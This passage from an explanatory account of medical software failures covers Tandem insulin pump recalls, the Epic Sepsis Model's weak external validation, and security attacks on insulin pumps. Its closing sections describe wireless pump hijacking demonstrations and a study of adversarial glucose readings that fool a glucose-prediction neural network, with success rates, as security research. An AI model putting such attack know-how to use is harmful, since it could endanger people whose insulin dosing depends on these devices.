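The first of Tandem's faults was in a phone app, not in the calculation of doses. On 12 February 2024 the company released version 2.7 of t:connect, an iPhone app that lets people see information from their t:slim X2 pump and control some of its functions. According to the FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* (2024), the app could crash repeatedly, with the iPhone automatically restarting it each time. The restarts caused so much Bluetooth traffic that the pump's battery could run down early. When the battery was empty, the pump shut down and insulin delivery stopped.

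The dosing software worked correctly throughout, so even a perfect test of the algorithm would have missed the fault. To find it, testers would have had to run a phone and a pump together for days and measure the battery. Restarting the app after it crashed, which normally helps, led to a long series of further crashes.

The recall covered 85,863 copies of the app. By 15 April 2024 Tandem had reports of 224 injuries, about one for every 383 copies, and no deaths. Tandem wrote to users on 26 March, six weeks after the release, telling them to install version 2.7.1 and advising them to charge the pump before sleeping.

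According to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:connect mobile app* (2024), Tandem warned users in August that batteries might still be draining after the update, and it released version 2.8.2 on 20 August. In October, 240 days after the faulty version came out, it told users to delete the app completely and reinstall version 2.8.2. The count of 224 injuries stops in April, so it leaves out anyone hurt during the four months when users thought 2.7.1 had fixed the fault.

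### Readings above 255

In early 2025 Tandem found a fault in its dosing software. Sensors sometimes lose contact with the pump, for example when the wearer's body blocks the signal. When contact returns, the software estimates the missing glucose trend from the readings at either end of the gap. Version 7.9, which ran Control-IQ+, got this trend wrong if either reading was above 255 mg/dL. The pump could then deliver too much or too little insulin.

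The FDA's records give the cause only as "software design change". But a programmer would be suspicious of the number 255, because it is the largest whole number that fits in eight bits, a common unit of computer memory. Software that tries to store a larger number in that space may start again from zero, so that 256 becomes 0 and 260 becomes 4. That this happened here is an inference, as neither the FDA nor Tandem has said so.

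It would explain why the error could go in both directions:

| Reading before the gap | Reading after the gap | What the software would see | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 260 | 250, then 4: a steep fall | Too little insulin |
| 260 | 250 | 4, then 250: a steep rise | Too much insulin |

Software that stored every reading above 255 as 255 would make smaller errors in the same directions. If someone's glucose dropped from 320 to 250, the software would record a drop of only 5, and the pump would not reduce insulin as much as it should. This error would be harder to catch because a fall of 5 looks normal, whereas a simple check could reject a fall from 250 to 4 in twenty minutes as impossible.

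Only 148 pumps had the faulty software. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) lists 85, and the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) lists 63. That was few enough for Tandem to phone every user, which it did on 28 February, one day after starting the recall. It told them to turn off Control-IQ+ immediately. The pumps could still deliver insulin at the wearer's programmed rates, so nobody had to go without insulin while waiting for a correction.

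Neither record includes a reason why the number was so small. Tandem may have staged the release, giving the new version to a few users and watching for problems before offering it to everyone. Or it may have caught the fault in the first days of an ordinary release. The users were spread over 29 states, which fits either explanation.

### A bolus the wearer did not request

A later fault affected far more pumps. Software versions 7.9.0.1 and 7.10.1 could deliver an unexpected correction bolus, but only when the pump was paired with a Dexcom G7 sensor. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026* (2025), a copy of the FDA's data, lists hypoglycaemia as the possible result. RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025), another copy, lists 122,958 pumps and a recall start date of 5 August 2025. The number of these pumps that delivered an unexpected bolus is unknown.

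A user of the Omnipod app could notice that .2 had turned into 2 and cancel the dose. Here the wearer typed nothing and had no reason to look at the screen, and the pump could deliver the bolus during the night.

The FDA nevertheless put this recall in Class II, while the recall for the gap fault in 148 pumps was Class I. The class doesn't depend on the number of users, so a fault that leads to a Class II recall can cause more injuries in total than one that leads to a Class I recall.

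The fault also shows how much testing a pump needs once it works with other companies' products. Tandem has two pumps, and its announcements and recall records mention at least three compatible sensors: the Dexcom G6, the Dexcom G7 and Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus. If both pumps worked with all three, every new version of the pump software would need testing on six pairs of pump and sensor, or twelve combinations if both iPhones and Android phones were included. This fault occurred only with a G7, so testing with the G6 alone would have missed it.

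### A false motor failure

The Mobi pump alerts its wearer with vibration and sound. Its software checks the electric current through the vibration motor, and if the current is out of range, the pump shows an alert called Malfunction 12 and shuts down. In three older software versions, the check could trigger this shutdown even when the motor was working properly. Insulin delivery then stopped, and the pump no longer communicated with the sensor or the phone app, so the wearer also lost the glucose readings.

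RecallCheck, which reproduces FDA data, attributes the false failure to a software issue and lists 17,745 pumps. Tandem wrote to users on 6 October 2025 and asked them to download corrected software, version 7.9.0.2. By 4 November, Tandem had reported four serious injuries and no deaths, according to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* (2025).

It would have been safer for a pump that couldn't vibrate to keep delivering insulin and repeat the warning until the wearer responded, at least while it could still sound an alarm. Shutting down deprives the wearer of insulin straight away, while the lost vibration matters only if something else goes wrong too. There is some logic in stopping the pump, because a wearer who is deaf or has turned the sound off might miss a warning that the insulin has run out.

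Even a very accurate check will produce false shutdowns if enough pumps run it often enough. Suppose each of the 17,745 pumps checked its motor 100 times a day and each check had a one-in-a-million chance of a false result. There would be nearly two false shutdowns a day, or about 650 a year. Requiring two or three failed checks in a row would prevent most of them if the errors were random, but it wouldn't help if the software misread the same motor every time.

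The corrected version also shows that installing the latest update does not prevent every fault. A Mobi owner who had installed version 7.9.0.1 before the August recall would have avoided the false motor failures, because that version is not on the FDA's list for Malfunction 12. But it is one of the versions that could deliver an unexpected bolus with a G7 sensor.

Another of the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* notices describes a similar shutdown with a physical cause. Faulty speaker wiring in some t:slim X2 pumps could trigger a malfunction and stop insulin delivery. HCAM's *FDA Alert*, a bulletin for nursing and assisted-living homes, reports 59 injuries and no deaths. Tandem responded with a software update even though the defect was in the wiring, so the type of correction does not reliably show what caused a fault.

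### False blockage alarms

The largest injury count, reported in November 2026, involved Tandem's Mobi pumps. Insulin pumps sound an alarm and stop when they detect a blockage, or occlusion, because kinked or clogged tubing can keep insulin from reaching the body. Some Mobi pumps did this when nothing was blocking the flow, and delivery stayed off until the wearer acknowledged the alarm and restarted it. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), which summarises the agency's notice of 25 November.

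That summary does not give a cause, so it would be wrong to count this as a software fault. Two details weakly suggest a hardware fault. First, *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump Recall* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Tandem is replacing only certain pumps, which owners have to identify by serial number. Pumps that run the same software would normally share a software fault whatever their serial number. Second, Recall Atlas' *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump recall (Nov 2026)* (2026) lists models that Tandem sold with several versions of the software. But all those versions could contain the same faulty code, which might cause trouble only in pumps with a slightly different part.

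Tandem issued new instructions to owners whose pumps are not being replaced. These can help only if the wearer hears the alarm and responds. A wearer who is awake can restart the pump within a minute or two and miss almost no insulin, but one who sleeps through the alarm may get none for hours.

Repeated false alarms also make real ones less useful. If a pump gives 20 false blockage alarms and one real one in a month, a wearer who restarts it each time without checking the tubing will be right 20 times out of 21, but the insulin still won't get through when the blockage is real.

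### Why stopping the pump is not safe

Many machines are designed to switch off when something goes wrong. This works well for radiotherapy because if the beam cuts out, the patient misses part of a session, which staff can make up later. The safety circuits that the Therac-25 lacked would have protected patients by switching off the beam.

An insulin pump has no equivalent safe state. Pumps use fast-acting insulin, so the wearer has no long-acting insulin in the body if delivery stops. If the pump stops for six hours overnight, the woman who needs 1 unit an hour misses 6 units, and each missed unit eventually raises her glucose by about 45 mg/dL. Her glucose could go from 110 to 380 mg/dL, and she would be at risk of ketoacidosis.

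A pump that stops delivering insulin leaves the user more time to act than one that delivers a large overdose, which can make someone unconscious before they can treat it. An alarm usually sounds after a shutdown, and a person with a syringe or an insulin pen can replace the missed insulin. This is why Tandem tells users to carry backup supplies. It is also a good reason for designers to prefer a pump that stops to one that overdoses, if those are the only choices.

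When Tandem told 148 users to turn off Control-IQ+, their pumps went back to a fixed background rate of insulin. That rate may be a little wrong for a particular night, but it is much better than no insulin. The same fallback would suit a pump that wrongly detects a motor failure, but not one with a real blockage, which stops insulin from getting through whatever the rate.

| Fault | Effect on insulin | Number recalled | Injuries reported | Class |
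|---|---|---|---|---|
| App drained battery (2024) | Stopped | 85,863 | 224 | I |
| Wrong trend across a gap (2025) | Too much or too little | 148 | No published count | I |
| Unexpected bolus (2025) | Too much | 122,958 | No published count | II |
| False motor failure (2025) | Stopped | 17,745 | 4 | I |
| False blockage alarms (2026) | Stopped until restarted | No published count | 1,248 | I |

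All the injuries in the table come from faults that stopped delivery, but this does not show that stopping is more dangerous than overdosing. The recall records for the two dosing faults don't include injuries. A person whose pump shut down with an alarm also knows what to report, while low blood sugar after an unexpected bolus, as with the Omnipod, could easily go unreported.

The counts also depend on how companies handle complaints. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA sent a warning letter to Beta Bionics, which makes a competing automated system, over its handling of complaints about severe low and high blood sugar. The 1,248 injuries could partly reflect more thorough reporting by Tandem.

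### What a small first release can catch

If Tandem did release version 7.9 in stages, doing so greatly limited the damage, because the same fault in 122,958 pumps would have exposed about 830 times as many people. However, rare faults can easily go undetected in a small first group.

The battery fault led to about one reported injury per 383 copies of the app, and the false motor failure to about one per 4,436 pumps. These rates make it possible to estimate the chance that a first group of a given size would include at least one injury:

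| People in the first group | Battery fault | False motor failure |
|---|---|---|
| 148 | 32% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 20% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 90% |

The estimates assume that the first group is like later users and keeps the product for as long as the people in the injury counts did. A company that waited for injuries would probably have missed both faults in a group of 148.

A company would do better to look for signs of a fault that appear before injuries occur. Batteries must have drained quickly in many more pumps than those linked to injuries, and a company could have seen this by comparing battery life before and after the update. For a dosing fault, it could run the old and new software on the same recorded readings and compare the doses. Much of the information needed already exists, because Tandem's pumps upload their data to the company's online system.

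Early releases find some faults. Recall Atlas lists a Class II recall, dated October 2026, of a test version of Tandem's iPhone app that could not pair with the FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus sensor. Only people who had installed the test version were exposed, but even a release to a few volunteers tests the software on patients who need insulin.

### What the trials found

Despite these faults, there is good evidence that automated insulin delivery helps. The usual measure is time in range, the share of the day when a person's glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. In a six-month trial called iDCL, automated delivery raised time in range from 61% to 71% in people with type 1 diabetes, a gain of 2.4 hours a day, with no increase in severe hypoglycaemia.

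*Toward fully algorithmic care for type 1 diabetes* (Maaz, Maaz and colleagues, 2026) cites this trial and several others. In one of them, ADAPT, automated delivery lowered HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months, by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for intensive daily injections with a glucose monitor. In a trial of 319 adults with type 2 diabetes who used insulin, HbA1c fell by 0.9 points with automated delivery and 0.3 without it.

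Tandem also announced that the trial in type 2 diabetes recorded no cases of ketoacidosis, and that in another trial, pregnant women with type 1 diabetes spent about three more hours a day in the narrower glucose range recommended for pregnancy when they used Control-IQ. Companies choose which results to advertise, but both trials were randomised and appeared in major medical journals.

Trials of this size can measure an average benefit well and still miss a rare fault. Even if all 319 people in the type 2 trial had worn the pump, there would have been only a 7% chance of seeing an injury as rare as those from the false motor failure. The participants also used the Dexcom G6 sensor, so the trial could not have revealed a fault that occurs only with the G7. Manufacturers also keep changing the software after a trial ends, so a patient who starts on a pump today gets a later version than the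 one tested.

The injury counts are weaker evidence against automation than they seem, because only the gap fault and the unexpected bolus came from software that decides how much insulin to give. A flat battery, a false motor failure or a false blockage alarm would also stop a pump whose owner set every dose by hand. These failures are reasons to improve pumps and backup plans, but they don't show that people should go back to adjusting their own doses.

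### The case for handing over more of the work

Maaz and colleagues think automated delivery should be the standard treatment for type 1 diabetes in people who can use it safely. They argue that it should be compared with the care patients actually get, with its occasional appointments and long delays, rather than with an ideal specialist who is always available. The pump's feedback loop can at least partly correct a background insulin rate that is wrong tonight, which a doctor who sees the patient every few months can't do.

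They would keep doctors involved. Specialists would make fewer routine adjustments to settings and concentrate on teaching patients and on difficult situations such as pregnancy, repeated hypoglycaemia, other illnesses and failures of the technology. For type 2 diabetes, they want automation only for particular tasks that trials have tested, because many of these patients are older and manage several diseases and drugs. They also ask for local testing, monitoring for gradual changes in performance, investigation of incidents, a way for people to override the software, and a fallback that needs no digital equipment. Where these are missing, they say, conventional care should remain the standard.

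The argument is convincing on the average benefit but less complete on faults that reach everyone at once, and it leaves out the pump recalls. Calling in a specialist when the technology fails works only if someone can tell that it has failed. Anyone who is awake would notice that a pump has stopped, but a sensor that reads 50 too high produces a record of nearly perfect glucose, and a busy clinic would decide it didn't need to see that patient. Occasional finger-prick tests would catch the error, and a clinic could ask for them even when the record looks good.

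Pump users also need to practise dosing themselves. If a pump stops for good, the user has to work out and inject each dose until a replacement arrives. Someone whose pump has made most of those decisions for years may have an insulin pen but not be sure how much to take. Clinics could write the doses down when they set up the pump and update them at each visit, which would cost very little.

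## A sepsis prediction model that performed worse in hospitals than its developer reported

Engineers could find and correct the causes of the faults in the insulin pumps and the veterans' drug checks. A prediction model can run exactly as written and still predict badly, with no faulty line of code to repair. The best-studied example is the Epic Sepsis Model, sold by Epic Systems, whose medical record software is used by more than half of US hospitals.

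Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a release from the University of Michigan's health policy institute. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in many milder illnesses.

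Epic built its first sepsis model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and released it in 2018. The model gives fixed weights to vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and other items from the patient's record, and combines them into a score from 0 to 100, which it recalculates every 15 minutes. The researcher Karandeep Singh explains in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is meant to be the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours.

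Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, chose 6. A nurse or doctor who gets an alert is supposed to examine the patient, and may then order blood tests or start antibiotics. The alert helps only if it arrives before the staff suspect sepsis and if they act on it.

### What the Michigan study found

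Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis. Their published totals give this breakdown:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
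| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity (share of true cases caught) of 33%. It flagged 18% of all hospitalisations, but only 12% of the flagged ones involved sepsis. Staff would have had to assess about 22 newly flagged patients a day to find fewer than three with sepsis.

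That is about eight patients per case if staff respond only to a patient's first alert. If they reassessed patients every time the score exceeded 6, they would need 109 assessments to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours, according to the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation.

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients who will develop sepsis above those who won't. Researchers usually measure it with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

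An AUROC of 0.63 does not mean that the model was right about 63% of patients. Only 7% of these hospitalisations involved sepsis, so a program that never raised an alert would be right about 93% of them but useless for detecting sepsis.

Calibration is a separate property that measures how well the scores match the actual risks. Among patients with a score of 6, about six in a hundred should develop sepsis within six hours. If a fault halved every score, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but a hospital with a threshold of 6 would stop getting alerts for everyone who used to score between 6 and 12. Wong, Otles and colleagues also judged the model to be poorly calibrated.

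### The patients whom doctors treated late

Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed still got antibiotics before sepsis began or within three hours of it. The other 680 or so did not get them in time. The model flagged another 183 patients who did not get timely antibiotics, and it could have helped these patients most.

The 183 patients are 7% of all patients with sepsis, although Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* describes them as 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians missed. The model flagged about 21% of the roughly 870 patients who were treated late, but staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients to find each one.

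### Predicting what clinicians already know

Singh, who worked on the study, attributed much of the gap between the two AUROCs to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments, and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. As a result, the model learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and it could not learn from cases they missed. Watson for Oncology likewise reproduced the habits of the doctors who trained it.

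Some of the model's inputs also depended on what clinicians did. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, a model that uses antibiotic orders as an input will raise the patient's score. The prediction looks accurate, but the doctor already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage because the inputs contain information about the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. They calculated the model's performance three times, each time leaving out more of the late scores:

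| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before clinicians ordered a sepsis test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did no better than chance. That row matters most in practice, because in 85% of sepsis cases clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. But leakage doesn't explain the whole drop, because less information is available early in a hospital stay. A simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders also got worse, falling from 0.60 to 0.51.

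### Patients unlike those in the training data

A model can also perform worse because the patients or medical practice differ from those in the data it was trained on, which is called distribution shift. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse at those where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Cancer treatment can cause fever and abnormal blood counts, so the signs of sepsis probably stand out less in cancer patients.

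Shift can also happen at a single hospital over time. When COVID-19 arrived, sepsis alerts jumped at 24 US hospitals, even though the hospitals had cancelled planned operations and so had fewer patients. Nurses had more alerts to answer, but the model had not necessarily become worse at ranking patients by risk. Kamran and colleagues cite evidence that its discrimination was similar in patients with and without COVID-19.

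### Epic's reply, and better results elsewhere

Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning hospitals need to do before using the model, and had used a low threshold, which suits a rapid-response team that wants to assess many patients. It said a higher threshold would suit ward doctors and nurses, who need fewer false alarms. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The news site Fierce Healthcare reported that Epic denied keeping the model secret, saying its customers can see the full formula.

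The objection about the threshold is only partly convincing. Michigan Medicine's threshold was within Epic's suggested range. With a higher threshold, the model would have raised fewer false alarms but missed more than 67% of cases. Changing the threshold also could not have raised the AUROC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients.

Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits and the same scores from Epic's newer model. Depending on the definition, the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94.

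Epic says in *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* that its model identified more patients correctly and triggered fewer alerts than an older checklist of vital signs and blood counts. If so, the model could still be an improvement for hospitals that had been using the checklist, even if its performance was mediocre.

There is also some evidence that the model helps patients. Dutta and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model. However, the study compared patients before and after the change and identified them from billing codes, so the death rate could have fallen because staff recorded more mild cases. For example, if 15 of 100 sepsis patients die in one year, and the next year has the same results plus 50 mild cases with one death, the death rate falls from 15% to 10.7% without any lives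 being saved.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of one set of fixed weights, and it was trained to predict sepsis as defined by clinical criteria. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own patients, which should reduce distribution shift.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. It outperformed the original at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. Its AUROC was only slightly lower, at 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers considered only the time before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

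The results still differed a great deal between sites:

| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

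If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. The model can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out the 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases in which the patient met the criteria within that hour. Counting them as missed would lower the share caught from 60% to about 42%, although an alert could not have given much warning in those cases.

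Dutta and colleagues tested the new model at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system for nearly six months without showing its scores to staff. With a threshold of 9, it caught 82% of cases, typically 3.4 hours before onset, and flagged about nine patients for every one who had sepsis. The original model had a similar false-alarm burden at Michigan but missed far more cases.

The comparison makes the new model look better than it is, though, because about two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and most of them were easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. Calibration also remained poor. Even at very high thresholds, no more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis, so a score of 90 did not mean a 90% risk.

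Neither 2026 study measured whether the new model saves lives. In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used the original model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one.

### Why there is no single patch or injury count

When Insulet corrected its app's decimal-point fault, every user who installed the update got the same fix. Each hospital that uses Epic's new version, however, has to retrain it, choose a threshold and decide who responds to the alerts. Performance at the four systems differed even after retraining, so good results at one hospital don't guarantee good results at another.

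The harm is also harder to count than the harm from overdoses. At Michigan, the model was in use during 38,455 hospitalisations and, by the researchers' definition, was wrong in 7,837 of them (1,709 missed cases and 6,128 false alarms). The number of patients harmed is unknown. Both the model and the doctors missed about 680 patients, who might have been treated just as late without the software. The model would have made their care worse only if the absence of an alert had reassured someone.

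False alarms do harm in less direct ways, which are unlikely to prompt an injury report. They take up time that staff could spend on other patients, and may lead to unnecessary antibiotics. Like the pumps' false blockage alarms, they can lead people to dismiss real ones. MedCity News (2021) reported concern that the warnings were distressing nurses, who wondered each time whether they were failing the patient.

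### How soon a hospital could find out

The Michigan study appeared in June 2021, about three years after Epic released the model, and Fierce Healthcare reports that the researchers described it as the first independent validation. A large hospital could have found the problem much sooner. With 100 sepsis cases, the margin of error on an AUROC of 0.63 is about 0.06 either way, which is small enough to rule out Epic's lowest figure of 0.76. Michigan Medicine had eight cases a day, so it would have reached 100 in about two weeks. It would then have had to wait for the patients to leave hospital, which typically took 11 days for those with sepsis. A small hospital with one case a week would need nearly two years to reach 100 cases.

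The hospital would also have to choose the right scores to test. If Michigan's staff had included every score until discharge, they would have found an AUROC of 0.87 and concluded the model was better than Epic claimed.

The safest time to test the model is during a silent run like the one at Mass General Brigham, because alerts that doctors see can affect the results used to judge the model. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics. Both orders count towards the usual clinical definition of sepsis, so a false alarm can be counted as correct. A correct alert can also be counted as a false alarm if early treatment prevents organ damage.

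Hospitals need to keep checking the model after the silent run, since their patients and practices will change. A daily count of alerts would show a sudden change like the one at the start of the pandemic, but not whether the extra alerts were right. To find that out, a hospital has to compare scores with diagnoses, as Dutta and colleagues did for each week of their study. They found no decline, though less than six months is a short time to look for one. Small hospitals could get an answer sooner by pooling their cases, but the model could still work badly at one of them even if its average across the group was good.

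## Attacks on insulin pumps and glucose prediction models

An attacker could cause a wrong dose by sending commands to an insulin pump or altering the glucose readings its software relies on. Security researchers have demonstrated attacks on pumps since 2011, but no patient is known to have been harmed by one.

Attacks are harder to test for than accidental faults. An accidental fault occurs whenever the conditions that trigger it are present, so a thorough enough test will find it. But an attacker can choose the timing, the patient and the size of the error, and can avoid the conditions the testers checked.

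### Demonstrations on wireless pumps

People usually wear a pump under their clothes, where the buttons are awkward to reach, so some pumps come with a wireless remote control. If the pump can't verify who sent a command, it will also carry out commands sent by a stranger.

Robertson (2011), in *Insulin pumps, monitors vulnerable to hacking*, reported the first of these demonstrations for the Associated Press. Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, had found that he could control his own pump from a couple of hundred feet away and make it deliver too much or too little insulin. He could also make two models of glucose monitor keep showing old readings, from up to half a mile away with a powerful antenna. The monitor attack can lead to a wrong dose even if the pump works normally. A patient who takes insulin to correct a reading of 200 mg/dL may take more if the monitor still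 shows 200 two hours later.

Radcliffe at first withheld the name of the pump's maker. Three weeks later he identified it as Medtronic and said the company had ignored his repeated warnings, according to a second report by Robertson (2011). The public record of the flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2011-3386* (2011), lists four Medtronic Paradigm models and notes that the company disputed its severity, calling the risk of deliberate tampering "extremely low".

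In October 2011 another researcher, Barnaby Jack of the security company McAfee, took control of a pump from up to 300 feet away. He told The Washington Times (2011) that he could keep it dispensing insulin until it was empty. A full reservoir typically holds about 300 units, more than a week's supply for someone who uses 40 units a day.

| Demonstration | What an attacker could do | Distance | What changed |
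|---|---|---|---|
| Medtronic Paradigm, August 2011 | Change doses or disrupt delivery | About 200 feet | Medtronic disputed the severity |
| Unnamed pump, October 2011 | Empty the reservoir into the wearer | Up to 300 feet | Jack told the maker |
| OneTouch Ping, 2016 | Order insulin | Up to 25 feet | Letters to patients, no software update |
| Medtronic MiniMed 508 and Paradigm, 2018 | Overdose the wearer or withhold insulin | Nearby | Recall and replacement in 2019 |

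### The OneTouch Ping warning

The OneTouch Ping insulin pump, made by Johnson & Johnson's Animas business, came with a remote control that exchanged unencrypted messages with the pump. Radcliffe told the company in April 2016 that a hacker could imitate the remote. Its technicians reproduced his findings, and in October it sent letters warning doctors and about 114,000 patients in the United States and Canada. Finkle's Reuters report, *Insulin Pump Vulnerable to Hacking*, cites experts who believed that no manufacturer had sent patients such a warning before.

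Johnson & Johnson called the probability of an attack extremely low, because an attacker would need expertise and sophisticated equipment and would have to be near the patient. It told CERT/CC (2016), a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, that it had no plans to update the pump's software. Worried patients could turn off the pump's radio or set a lower maximum dose. Radcliffe, who had accused Medtronic of ignoring him, thought these steps would keep users safe.

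Turning off the radio removed a rare risk of attack, but it also stopped the glucose meter from sending its readings to the pump. The user had to type them in, which added a daily chance of a typing error like those in the insulin calculators. A lower maximum dose was probably better for most people, though a limit on each dose gives much less protection unless the pump also limits the total over several hours.

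### The Medtronic recall

Two other researchers, Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts, publicised flaws in Medtronic's MiniMed 508 and Paradigm pumps in August 2018. Medtronic and the US authorities warned customers, but months of negotiation produced no fix. MassDevice, a trade news site, reported that the researchers then built a phone app to show that the flaws could kill.

Medtronic recalled the pumps in June 2019. The FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) explains that the company couldn't update them, so the only remedy was to replace them. The American Hospital Association (2019) reported that an estimated 4,000 Americans were still using the recalled models. The FDA advised patients waiting for a replacement to keep the pump under their control, not to share its serial number, and to cancel any bolus they hadn't intended.

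The recall covered every version of the four models named in 2011. The two public accounts don't show whether Rios and Butts found the same flaw as Radcliffe, but people had worn those pumps for nearly eight years after the first public warning.

Some wearers had a reason to keep their older Medtronic pumps. The open radio link also let a home-made controller adjust the dose, and hobbyists had used it to build their own automated insulin systems. For these users, switching to a more secure pump could mean losing a system that worked for them.

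### Whether anyone has been hurt

When Medtronic recalled its pumps in 2019, the FDA knew of no reports that these flaws had harmed anyone. In 2024, Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues wrote in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* that nobody had reported a real attack on a system that manages blood glucose.

This is fairly good evidence that such attacks are rare, but it can't rule out a few. Low glucose is common in people who take insulin, and a doctor treating someone for it would probably suspect a misjudged meal long before an attack. The pump's record of past doses might show a bolus that the wearer didn't order, but someone would have to check it.

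Accidental faults have led to far more reported injuries than attacks have. The app that drained Tandem's pump batteries led to 224 reported injuries, and the false blockage alarms to 1,248. In 2011 Wanda Moebius, of the device makers' trade association, argued that patients faced more danger from not monitoring their glucose than from hackers. The figures since then support her. Her argument shows that patients should keep using the devices, but it doesn't justify manufacturers leaving them insecure.

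### Altered readings and a model that predicts glucose

An insulin pump that rejects all unauthorized commands can still deliver the wrong dose if someone tampers with its data. Elnawawy and colleagues, most of them at the University of British Columbia, studied this kind of attack using adversarial inputs, which are data altered deliberately to make a model give a wrong output.

The researchers used eight weeks of recordings from each of six people with type 1 diabetes, with a glucose reading about every five minutes. The commercial app they had in mind relies on an undisclosed method, so they substituted a published neural network that predicts glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead from recent readings, insulin doses, meals and other data. Its typical error with genuine readings was about 18 mg/dL.

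The imagined attacker could change only the readings from the glucose sensor. He could see the user's meals and insulin doses but not alter them, and he knew nothing about the model's internal workings. An attack succeeded if the model predicted high glucose when the true level was normal or low. "High" meant above 125 mg/dL for someone who was fasting, or above 180 after a meal. The success rates varied widely between patients:

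| True glucose | State | Hardest patient to attack | Easiest patient to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fasting | 67.4% | 100% |
| Normal | After a meal | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low | Fasting | 72.4% | 100% |
| Low | After a meal | 28.0% | 100% |

Attacks worked better on fasting patients because the readings needed a smaller change to reach the lower threshold. Elnawawy and colleagues suspect that the more resistant patients had better models because their histories were richer, but did not test this.

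The false readings were above the threshold for high glucose, so these results don't reveal a weakness specific to neural networks. The ordinary bolus formula would calculate the wrong dose every time, because it uses whatever reading it receives. The neural network did better in the hardest case, where it predicted high glucose only 28% of the time despite the false readings, presumably because the rest of the patient's data was inconsistent with high glucose.

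### From a wrong prediction to a wrong dose

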